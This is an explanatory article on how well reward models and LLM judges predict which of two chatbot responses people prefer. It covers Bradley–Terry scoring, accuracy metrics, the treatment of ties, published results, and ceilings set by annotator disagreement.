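# Can learned scoring models predict which chatbot response people prefer?

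## What is a preference predictor, and what counts as beating chance?

A preference predictor is a program that takes a prompt and two chatbot responses and estimates which response a person would choose. Developers use these programs in place of human readers, who are slow and expensive. The two common kinds are reward models and large language model (LLM) judges. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained on past human choices to give each response a single score. An LLM judge is a general-purpose LLM without this retraining, and the user instructs it to say which response is better. The term "learned judge" covers both kinds when they are used to evaluate responses.

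These predictors usually do better than a coin toss on human choices not used in their training, though often not by much. How meaningful that margin is depends on where the choices came from and how one counts correct predictions.

### Preference pairs and the people behind them

The data consist of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert gives an example about the capital of France. Response A is "Paris." Response B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator picks B. Both answers are correct, and the label does not record why the annotator preferred B. The reason could have been the extra facts or just the length, and a second annotator who wanted a one-word answer could just as reasonably have picked A. The same lecture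 shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, for which there is no correct answer.

Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the "chosen" response is often only better than the alternative shown, not correct in any absolute sense, and sometimes both are wrong.

Many of these labels come from paid annotators, whom AI companies hire through specialist vendors. Lambert says a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and a typical one runs for six weeks, with the early batches most likely to be discarded. Companies also show two responses side by side in their own products and ask ordinary users to pick. The best-known public source is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. Users vote for the better answer, or press "tie" or "both are bad", and learn the models' names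 only after voting (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The site had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024. LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025.

Paid annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one response over the other. Some early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Developers usually reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

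Preference pairs are mainly used to train chatbots and to evaluate them. The documentation of the AI company Thinking Machines describes two ways to train with them. A developer can train a reward model on the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to push a chatbot towards high-scoring responses, or can skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly towards the chosen responses (direct preference optimization). For evaluation, Arena's public leaderboard ranks models by users' votes. In May 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group then running Arena, offered $100,000 in prizes for the programs that best predicted which response users would prefer, and supplied over 55,000 conversations to train on.

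### From pairs to scores

A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next word. To build a reward model, a developer adds a small layer, called a scalar head, that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the end of the response. The result is a single number, r, for that prompt and response.

Nobody tells the model what r should be. The training data contain only choices, so the developer needs a rule connecting scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it as follows. Suppose each response has a positive strength p, and the probability that a person picks A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^r, so that scores can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A)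 then gives

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If response A scores 1.4 and response B scores 1.0, the gap is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that about 60 people in 100 would choose A. Scores of 101.4 and 101.0 would give the same prediction, since only the gap enters the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns that a score on its own has no probabilistic meaning.

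Training consists of making the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With the gap of 0.4, the loss is 0.51 if the person chose A and 0.91 if the person chose B. The procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The steepness of the loss determines how strongly a pair affects the model, and it equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Mistaken labels therefore have the most effect where the model was most confidently right. A pair that the model already predicts correctly at 98% barely changes it, but if the annotator clicked the wrong button on that pair, the steepness is 0.98, close to the maximum.

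An LLM judge instead follows a written prompt to compare the two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a prompt that has become a standard example. It contains the user's question, both answers, and instructions to compare them impartially, give a short explanation, and end with a verdict of A, B or tie. The judge reads the two answers together, so its verdict can change when they swap places. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a win only when the two verdicts matched. A standard reward model scores each response separately, so order cannot affect its scores. But it gives no reasons, and it has no natural way to produce a tie, because two different responses almost never get exactly equal scores.

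### Counting the hits

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds half credit for ties, so a model that gives every response the same score gets exactly 50%. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), pairwise accuracy is the primary measure for reward models, largely because it requires only the human labels.

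The pairs have to be held out, meaning the model never saw them in training. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers trained reward models on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses. When they built training pairs from every possible combination of hypotheses, accuracy was near 90% on the training pairs and below 60% on the test pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs is almost no help in judging how well the model would predict a new choice.

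Accuracy ignores confidence, so a score gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a large one. Log loss, the average of the training loss above over held-out pairs, does account for confidence. Lower is better, and a predictor that always assigns 50% to each response scores 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Suppose two predictors both pick the chosen response 60% of the time. If one always assigns its pick a 60% probability, its log loss is 0.673, slightly better than chance. If the other always assigns 90%, its log loss is 0.984, so it beats chance on accuracy but is much worse than chance on log loss.

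The third measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with chance at 0.5. If the positives are chosen responses and the negatives are rejected ones, AUC differs from pairwise accuracy because it also compares responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses scores of 3 and 2 on one prompt, and 0 and −1 on another. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but its AUC is 0.75 because it misorders one of the four possible pairings of a chosen and a rejected response (0 against 2). This isn't a flaw in the model, since Bradley–Terry training doesn't require scores for different prompts to share a common scale.

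Studies also differ in what they use AUC for. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports it alongside pairwise accuracy for predicting human choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for a separate task, telling correct answers from incorrect ones, after rescaling the scores within each prompt. An AUC of 0.74 in one paper is not directly comparable to an accuracy of 74% in another.

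### What to do with ties

Ties are common enough to change a predictor's reported accuracy. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes and found that roughly 30–40% of the votes were draws. An evaluator can drop ties, which leaves two outcomes and a 50% chance of guessing correctly, or keep them as a third outcome, which lowers that chance to 33%. Frick and colleagues drop them when they compute accuracy.

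Counting or excluding draws can greatly change a predictor's measured accuracy. Tang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to whole AI systems, as Arena does, and predicted each vote from the two systems' past results without looking at the responses. On votes about search-equipped chatbots, this method was right 46.3% of the time with draws included and 64.6% with draws excluded. Even 33%, the score from guessing at random among win, loss and draw, is a slightly low baseline for the first figure, because a program that always answers "draw" scores 40% if 40% of votes are draws. Zheng and colleagues found a similar difference in 2023 when they tested three models as judges of Arena votes. One of them, GPT-4, agreed with the voters on 64% of votes with draws included and 87% with draws excluded. The second figure covers only 1,944 of the 3,066 votes, and the excluded votes include those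 where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

Dropping ties also changes which questions remain. Tang and colleagues had a language model rate 3,000 prompts and found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. These modest effects suggest that the remaining pairs lean towards harder and more subjective questions. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties as a third outcome and proves that ignoring them can bias the estimated strength of people's preferences. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the 2025 votes, "both bad" has the same code as a loss, so an analyst who removes only the votes coded as ties will keep some pairs in which the voter preferred neither response.

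### Two ways to beat a coin

Suppose a predictor gets 55% of held-out pairs right, with ties dropped. Whether that beats chance depends first on the number of pairs. The accuracy of random guessing on n pairs has a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of 0.5/√n. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 55% is more than three standard errors above 50%, and random guessing would do as well less than once in a thousand tries. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, and random guessing would reach 55% nearly one time in five.

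Real test sets can be too small to measure accuracy precisely. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model picked the human winner in 57.3% of 195 coding pairs. The standard error is 3.6 points, so the result is about two standard errors above chance. The model probably does beat chance, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from just over 50% to about 64%.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, and often they aren't. Lambert notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT project had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, so 1,000 pairs could come from as few as 28 prompts. A model that handles one prompt badly may well get many of that prompt's pairs wrong. The true uncertainty is then larger than 1.6 points, conceivably several times larger.

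Statistical significance is a low bar. With 10,000 independent pairs, the standard error falls to half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 51% would pass the usual test. But an accuracy of 55% is much less impressive in practical use. The predictor is wrong on 45 pairs in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. A program that had the right answer for one pair in ten and guessed on the rest would do as well. Such a predictor is of very little help in judging whether a particular user would like a particular reply, though its slight advantage over chance may still add up over thousands of comparisons between the same two AI systems.

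It is less clear why the margin is modest. The models may be missing things that any careful reader would notice, in which case better models should close the gap. The labels may also be flawed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and Oprea and Bâra add that a single "chosen" label combines helpfulness, correctness, safety and tone. Or people may want different things from the same prompt, in which case even a perfect predictor would get many individual votes wrong.

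## How often do reward models pick the response people chose?

Published reward models typically pick the chosen response in about 60 to 75% of held-out pairs. Accuracy within that range depends heavily on whose choices the model has to predict and how different the two responses are. One well-known model scores 74% on a group of older human-preference test sets and 61% on Arena votes.

### Company reward models, 2020 to 2024

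In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers asked labelers to compare pairs of summaries and trained a reward model on their answers. Meta later tested its helpfulness reward model, described in *Llama 2* (2023), on the same comparisons, and it picked the preferred summary 75.5% of the time. That is a good result, since OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on only 72% of comparisons. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) reports a similar agreement rate, 72.6%, for OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which extended the method from summaries to general instructions.

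For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful of two responses at every turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The reward models' accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn of a conversation and nearly constant after that. Each doubling of the training data added a roughly constant number of percentage points, as did each doubling of the model's size.

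The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, became a standard public test. Qin and colleagues measured 58.9% accuracy on it for Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, 71.7% for a Llama chat model with 7 billion, and 72.0% for one with 13 billion. Pythia differs from the Llama models in more than size, so the 13-point gap can't be attributed to size alone. Within the Llama family, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

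Meta's own data were larger and harder to predict. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the chat model, and had to choose one response. Meta gathered about 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches and held out 1,000 from each batch for testing. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a response that fully answers a dangerous request is helpful but unsafe. The helpfulness model picked the response annotators chose in 63.2% of Meta's held-out helpfulness pairs, and the safety model did so in 64.5% of the held-out safety pairs.

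Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, report similar numbers for a Chinese chatbot. They trained reward models on 221,866 comparisons after removing ties and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A). On an internal test set, accuracy was 65% for the model with 32 billion parameters and 59% for the one with 6 billion. On the training pairs, it was only 68% and 64%. Poor generalization therefore doesn't explain most of the errors, since the models also got about a third of the training pairs wrong.

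### Predicting votes on Arena

Arena votes come from people who typed their own questions and had no annotation guidelines. Frick and colleagues used a sample of these votes for the human-preference half of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They drew 50,000 votes so that each of 20 chatbots appeared about equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept a random 16,038 votes. These came from 6,120 people, and a little over half of the prompts were in English. They chose strong, popular chatbots that had already gone through preference training because they expected the responses to be harder to tell apart.

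The best of the 13 reward models in the 2024 results, Athene-RM-70B, picked the response the voter preferred in 66.6% of votes, excluding ties. The median was 61.0% and the lowest was 56.6%. The best combination of LLM judges scored slightly higher than Athene, at 68.6%. A rule that always picks the longer response scored 59.8%, which beat five of the 13 reward models. If about a third of the votes were ties, as in other Arena data, the standard error on these figures is about half a point, so Athene's lead over the length rule is too large to be sampling error. Athene's accuracy varied little with the type of prompt, at 66.4% on hard prompts, 66.9% on easy ones, 66.9% on coding and 68.6% on math.

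These figures are far below the 90% or so that reward models reach on some other benchmarks. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which people had verified that one was better, often for a concrete reason such as a bug in the code. ArmoRM, then the leading open model, averaged about 91% across the benchmark's four main sections and 74.3% across four older human-preference test sets, but got 60.6% on the PPE votes. Spotting a planted bug is an easier and better-defined task than predicting which of two competent answers a person prefers.

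*DualEval*, a newer paper co-written by Arena staff, describes Arena's in-house reward model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on over five million preference pairs. On 891 held-out Arena pairs with a clear winner, it picked the winner in 73.9% of coding pairs, 87.5% of math pairs, 71.5% of pairs on other specialist subjects and 74.2% of everyday pairs. Its overall accuracy was 75.3%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. There were only 120 math pairs, so the true accuracy for math could be anywhere from about 82% to 93%. A public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored 61.9% on the same 891 pairs.

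The in-house model has at least two advantages over the public one, its size and its millions of training pairs, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The difference between 66.6% in 2024 and 75.3% in 2026 doesn't measure two years of progress either, because the two tests used different pairs. For the newer test, an LLM selected prompts that clearly belonged to one of the four groups, while PPE took a broad sample.

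| Human labels | Reward model | Test pairs | Ties | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Llama 2 helpfulness | — | forced choice | 75.5% | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic helpfulness | Llama 2 helpfulness | — | forced choice | 72.0% | *Llama 2* |
| Anthropic harmlessness | Llama 2 safety | — | forced choice | 74.7% | *Llama 2* |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-13B-chat | — | forced choice | 72.0% | Qin and colleagues |
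| HH-RLHF | Pythia-410M | — | forced choice | 58.9% | Qin and colleagues |
| Meta helpfulness | Llama 2 helpfulness | 1,000 per weekly batch | forced choice | 63.2% | *Llama 2* |
| Meta safety | Llama 2 safety | 1,000 per weekly batch | forced choice | 64.5% | *Llama 2* |
| ChatGLM annotators | ChatGLM-32B | — | filtered out | 65% | Hou and colleagues |
| ChatGLM annotators | ChatGLM-6B | — | filtered out | 59% | Hou and colleagues |
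| Four older public sets, averaged | ArmoRM | about 17,200 | none in data | 74.3% | Lambert and colleagues |
| PPE, Arena votes | Athene-RM-70B | 16,038 before dropping ties | dropped | 66.6% | Frick and colleagues |
| PPE, Arena votes | ArmoRM | 16,038 before dropping ties | dropped | 60.6% | Frick and colleagues |
| Arena votes, four subject groups | Arena in-house, 32B | 891 | dropped | 75.3% | *DualEval* |
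| Arena votes, four subject groups | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 891 | dropped | 61.9% | *DualEval* |

Accuracy often depends as much on the test set as on the model. Meta's helpfulness model did nine points better on Anthropic's helpfulness labels than on Meta's, even though Meta's labels made up half of its training data. One likely reason is that both responses in Meta's pairs came from variants of the same chatbot and were often similar. Meta's annotators had to choose even when they were unsure, while Arena users could vote for a tie, and the Arena accuracy figures exclude ties. This difference probably explains some of the gap between Meta's 63% and the better Arena results.

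LMSYS's 2024 contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, kept tied votes in its data. Entrants had to predict a hidden set of 25,000 votes on responses from more than 70 chatbots. For each vote, they estimated the probability that the first chatbot won, that the second won, and that the two tied. The contest scored these probabilities by log loss.

An entry that gives each outcome one third scores ln 3, or 1.099. Knowing how common ties are barely helps. If 30% of votes are ties and the two chatbots split the rest evenly, an entry that always submits those shares scores 1.096. An entry that puts 50% on its favorite outcome, splits the rest evenly, and is right half the time scores 1.040. If it puts 60% on its favorite and is right 60% of the time, it scores 0.950. A gap of a few hundredths on such a leaderboard therefore reflects a substantial difference in predictive skill.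 A score just under 1.0 is still much closer to guessing than to certainty, since it corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 37% for the actual outcome, compared with 33% for uniform guessing.

### Where accuracy is close to 50%

Meta's reward models were less accurate on pairs that annotators found hard to separate. The annotators rated each choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", and *Llama 2* gives the accuracy for each rating. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model scored 80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7%, from the strongest preference to the weakest. The safety model's accuracy on safety pairs fell more steeply, from 94.3% to 76.3%, 65.7% and 55.3%.

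The overall average doesn't show this spread. The safety model's overall accuracy was 64.5%, close to its result on the "slightly better" pairs. At most 24% of the safety pairs can have been rated "significantly better", because a larger share would push the average above 64.5% even if every other pair had the lowest accuracy of 55.3%. The same calculation gives a limit of 33% for helpfulness. So at least three quarters of the safety pairs and two thirds of the helpfulness pairs had a weaker rating.

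Low accuracy on nearly equal pairs may reflect annotators' uncertainty rather than a fault in the reward model. An annotator who is unsure but has to choose may go by a slight personal preference or pick almost at random. Meta found that its annotators also agreed with one another less often on similar responses. It argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving a chatbot, which seems right because mistaking a slightly worse answer for a slightly better one does little harm. But an evaluator can't discard the hard pairs in advance, because the rating that identifies them came from the person who made the choice.

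Meta did try to use the ratings in training. It changed the loss for each pair to

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where m is a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. The model now has to put a wider gap between two responses when the annotator saw a clear difference. This raised accuracy mainly on the more distinct pairs. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the strength of preference in HH-RLHF pairs and used those ratings as margins. Accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%, a small gain. Weak preferences are still worth keeping as training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labels that annotators gave with low confidence helped the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it less accurate.

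Small models also come fairly close to chance. Pythia-410M scored 58.9% on HH-RLHF, ChatGLM-6B scored 59%, and a model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 57.2% in PPE. But size alone does not ensure a high score, since the lowest in PPE, 56.6%, came from a reward model with 27 billion parameters.

Accuracy can fall further when a model predicts the choices of people unlike those who supplied its training data. Meta tested two public reward models on its own labels. SteamSHP-XL scored 75.7% on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which the same group had built from online forums, but 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness pairs. The Open Assistant reward model scored 71.7% on OpenAI's summaries and 53.8% on Meta's pairs. Both models were based on fairly small language models, which may explain part of the gap to Meta's 63.2%, but their higher scores on the other datasets show that they could learn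 some people's preferences quite well. GPT-4, which also had no training on Meta's labels, scored 58.6%.

A reward model can do worse than chance on a kind of data it wasn't trained on. SteamSHP-XL scored only 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, where guessing would score about 50%. It may have tended to pick responses that answered the question, while Anthropic's annotators preferred responses that declined to help with something harmful. Meta's two reward models showed a milder version of this conflict. The safety model scored only 56.2% on Meta's helpfulness pairs overall, and 64.6% on the pairs with the strongest preferences.

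Lambert and colleagues provide the largest set of near-chance results. They tested chatbots trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). Such a chatbot has no separate reward model, but it still contains an implicit reward for each response:

r = β log(π(response) / π₀(response)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π is the probability that the adjusted chatbot would write the response, π₀ is the probability that the original model would, and β is a constant. A response gets a high score if the adjustment made it more likely. The prompt term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels.

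The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over four older human-preference test sets, with about 17,200 pairs. Nine DPO chatbots among the 20 top-ranked open models scored between 48.4% and 55.7%. Reward models trained as classifiers to output a single score got between 71.4% and 75.3%. The DPO chatbots did much better on RewardBench's ordinary chat section, where the better response is usually obvious, scoring between 82% and 98%. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, for example, got 97.5% there and 52.8% on the older sets. The type of model may explain part of the classifiers' lead on the older sets. Training data may also contribute, because some of the classifiers may have learned from data much like those sets.

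Published near-chance results on a whole test set seem to be uncommon outside such cases of transfer. This may be partly because developers have little reason to release a reward model that failed on their own annotators' labels.

Some near-chance scores are poor evidence of a model's overall accuracy. Frick and colleagues report results for only those votes where the shorter response won. On these, Athene-RM-70B scored 55.8%, and three other reward models scored between 38% and 40%. The voter's choice determines which pairs enter this subset, so a model that favours longer responses will do badly on it and correspondingly well on the votes where the longer response won. The scores are evidence of a bias towards length, and overall accuracy should be measured on all the votes together.

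### Why scoring responses one at a time looks worse

Researchers can also make a useful reward model look almost worthless by testing it the wrong way. Suppose an analyst splits every preference pair into two rows, labels one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and measures how well the reward score separates the two labels, as in a standard classification problem. The result can be close to chance even when the same scores predict choices within pairs fairly well.

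This is because scores vary from prompt to prompt, so in the mixed rows a rejected answer to one prompt can easily outscore a chosen answer to another. Every prompt contributes exactly one chosen and one rejected response, so the prompt itself doesn't help predict the label, and score differences between prompts only add noise.

An example with normally distributed scores shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each score is the sum of a prompt effect, shared by both responses, and a part specific to the response. The response-specific part is 0.5 higher on average for chosen responses, and it varies independently for each response with a variance of 0.5. The gap within a pair then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its standard deviation (SD) is also 1. The model is right whenever the gap is positive, which happens with probability

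Φ(0.5 / 1) = 0.69,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Pairwise accuracy is 69%.

Now let the prompt effect have an SD of 2, and hence a variance of 4. AUC, computed on the mixed rows, compares a random chosen response with a random rejected one, and these nearly always come from different prompts. The average difference is still 0.5. But the two prompt effects no longer cancel, so the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 9 and its SD is 3. The AUC is

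Φ(0.5 / 3) = 0.57.

The scores have not changed at all, and neither have the human choices. In general, if the gap within a pair has mean μ and SD s, and the prompt effect has SD τ, then

pairwise accuracy = Φ(μ / s), and pooled AUC = Φ(μ / √(s² + 2τ²)).

With μ = 0.5 and s = 1, the AUC is 0.69 when prompts have no effect, 0.61 when τ is 1, and 0.53 when τ is 4. Pairwise accuracy is 69% in all three cases.

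The figure is lower still if the analyst picks a cutoff and labels every response above it "chosen". The best cutoff is halfway between the two averages, 0.25 from each. When τ is 2, the scores within each group have an SD of √4.5, or about 2.12, so the share of correct labels is Φ(0.25 / 2.12), or about 55%. The same reward model can have an accuracy of 69% or 55% on the same data, depending on whether the analyst compares the responses within each pair or applies one cutoff to all of them.

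In practice, reward model scores depend heavily on the prompt. Hou and colleagues found that their model's scores differed widely between tasks, such as creative writing and mathematics, and between prompts within a task. They concluded that a high score does not reliably indicate a good response unless the prompt is also considered. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined a model trained on the HH-RLHF dataset. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses across the dataset was about 1 point, yet one chosen response scored 4.79, while a bare "I don't know" to a different question scored −7.19. The second response was the researcher's own test case, so the 12-point difference is not typical of the dataset.

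The remedy is to compare the two scores within each pair, or equivalently to subtract the pair's average score from both before mixing the rows. Hou and colleagues did something similar when they used their reward model to train a chatbot. They generated a reference response to each prompt and rewarded the chatbot only for the difference between its score and the reference's. Without a record of which responses were paired, an analyst cannot recover the pairwise accuracy. For example, an AUC of 0.57 could come from a model that is right on 57% of pairs or from one that is right on 69%.

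## How accurate could any predictor be when people disagree?

If a reward model picks the chosen response in 70% of pairs, some of its errors may be unavoidable. When 70 of 100 people prefer response A and 30 prefer B, a predictor that doesn't know who is voting can do no better than always answering A, which is wrong for 30 of the voters. The accuracy ceiling is the highest pairwise accuracy that any predictor could reach on a given set of labels.

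Researchers seldom measure the accuracy ceiling. They usually report annotator agreement, which is how often two people judging the same pair of responses choose the same one. Agreement limits where the ceiling can be. If two people agree on 63% of pairs, the ceiling is between 63% and 75.5%. If they agree on 73%, it is between 73% and 84%.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Take a single pair, and let p be the share of people who prefer A. A predictor that answers A is right with probability p, and one that answers B is right with probability 1 − p. The best predictor sides with the majority, so its accuracy on this pair is

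q = max(p, 1 − p).

Now ask two people, picked independently and at random. They both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so the probability that they agree is

g = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, the best predictor always picks the majority's choice and is right 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time, because each has a 30% chance of being in the minority.

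The difference q − g equals (1 − q)(2q − 1), which is never negative because q is at least 0.5. The average of q over all pairs is the ceiling, C, and the average of g is the mean agreement, A, so C can't be lower than A.

For the upper limit, solve the second formula for q, which gives q = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2. This curve is concave: it rises steeply at first and then flattens. A mixture of high-agreement and low-agreement pairs therefore has a lower average q than a set in which every pair has the same, average agreement. Together, the two limits are

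A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

For A = 0.63, the square root is √0.26, or about 0.51, and the upper limit is 0.755. For A = 0.73, the square root is √0.46, or about 0.68, and the upper limit is 0.84.

The mix of pairs determines where the ceiling falls between these limits. Suppose everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and people split evenly on the other 74%. Agreement is then 63%. The best predictor is right on all of the first group and half of the second, which is also 63%, the lower limit. If every pair instead splits people 75.5 to 24.5, agreement is still 63%, but the best predictor is right 75.5% of the time.

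Real data contain both evenly split and unanimous pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that divided annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they all agreed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) analyzes a smoother mix, in which choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the scores of the two responses come from a bell curve. In one case, annotators pick the higher-scoring response 72.5% of the time, so the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is also 72.5%. Two annotators would agree on about 64% of those pairs, and that agreement rate alone would allow a ceiling anywhere from 64% to 76%. If real preferences are similar, the ceiling is nearer the upper limit than the lower one.

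### Beating annotator agreement is not superhuman

A model can match people's choices more often than people match one another, even if its judgment is no better than theirs. When two people's choices are compared, either person may be in the minority. A model trained on many people's choices can learn what most of them prefer, and if it does, it is wrong only when the person it is predicting is in the minority.

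Groups of people get the same advantage. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single labeler agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, while the majority choice of three labelers agreed with them on 77%. Taking the majority removed some of the minority choices, which raised agreement without any labeler getting better at judging summaries.

The size of that gain is also a clue to how the disagreement was spread across pairs. If it had all come from evenly split pairs, a majority of three labelers would have matched the researchers no more often than one labeler did. If every pair had split people in the same proportion, agreement with the researchers would have risen from 72% to about 78%. The actual figure of 77% is close to that, which suggests a ceiling well above 72%. This is only a clue, because the figures cover a subset of the data and treat researchers and labelers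 as one population.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found something similar with an LLM judge. In that study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five people rating each. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.583 against the average human rating, while individual crowdworkers scored 0.320 against the average of the others. The researchers inspected disagreements between o3 and the crowdworkers and tended to side with o3, so better judgment may have contributed to o3's higher score, though the two scores alone can't establish that.

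### What the limits assume

The derivation assumes that each label is one person's vote and that the predictor has no information about that person. It also requires two annotators who choose independently and come from the same population as the voter.

Annotators' labels are not independent when they confer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Putting 95% into the formula would therefore not give the accuracy ceiling for predicting labels from people working alone. The higher agreement does suggest that discussion can settle much of the original disagreement.

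If the two annotators come from different populations, their agreement rate no longer puts an upper limit on a predictor's accuracy. If crowdworkers always agreed with each other but often disagreed with researchers, agreement between the groups would be low, yet a predictor could learn to match the crowdworkers every time. The agreement rate still gives a lower limit on the best predictor's accuracy, because copying a randomly chosen researcher is one way to predict crowdworkers' choices, and the best predictor must do at least as well.

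Maximum accuracy is higher when each label is the majority of several votes. If every pair splits people 75.5 to 24.5, a predictor that always picks the more popular response would match a single vote 75.5% of the time and the majority of three votes 85% of the time.

A predictor that knew each voter's tastes could also exceed the ceiling if those tastes were stable. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model follows if each response has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. All the randomness then comes from which annotator sees the pair. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues, however, that some annotators' answers reflect only a weak or passing preference, and others reflect none. The arithmetic still holds if p means the probability that a random person picks A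 on a random occasion. But the ceiling would then partly reflect how inconsistent each person's own choices are, and knowing the voter would help less.

### How often annotators agree

Published agreement rates mostly fall between 60% and 80%, and they come from considerably different procedures. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

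Anthropic chose the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF mainly by how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were. It didn't filter them by agreement, and when it checked later, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Because that figure compares two different groups, on its own it shows only that the best possible accuracy at predicting crowdworkers' labels is at least 63%. The range of 63% to 75.5% holds only if researchers and crowdworkers have the same preferences.

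Agreement depends on what annotators are asked as well as on who they are. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict on each pair agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Separate questions spare annotators from having to decide how much weight to give each quality when one answer is useful and the other is risky.

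| Labels | Who was compared | Agreement | Range for the ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | labelers with each other | 72% | 72–83% | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| InstructGPT | training labelers with each other | 72.6% | 73–84% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| InstructGPT | held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% | 77–87% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
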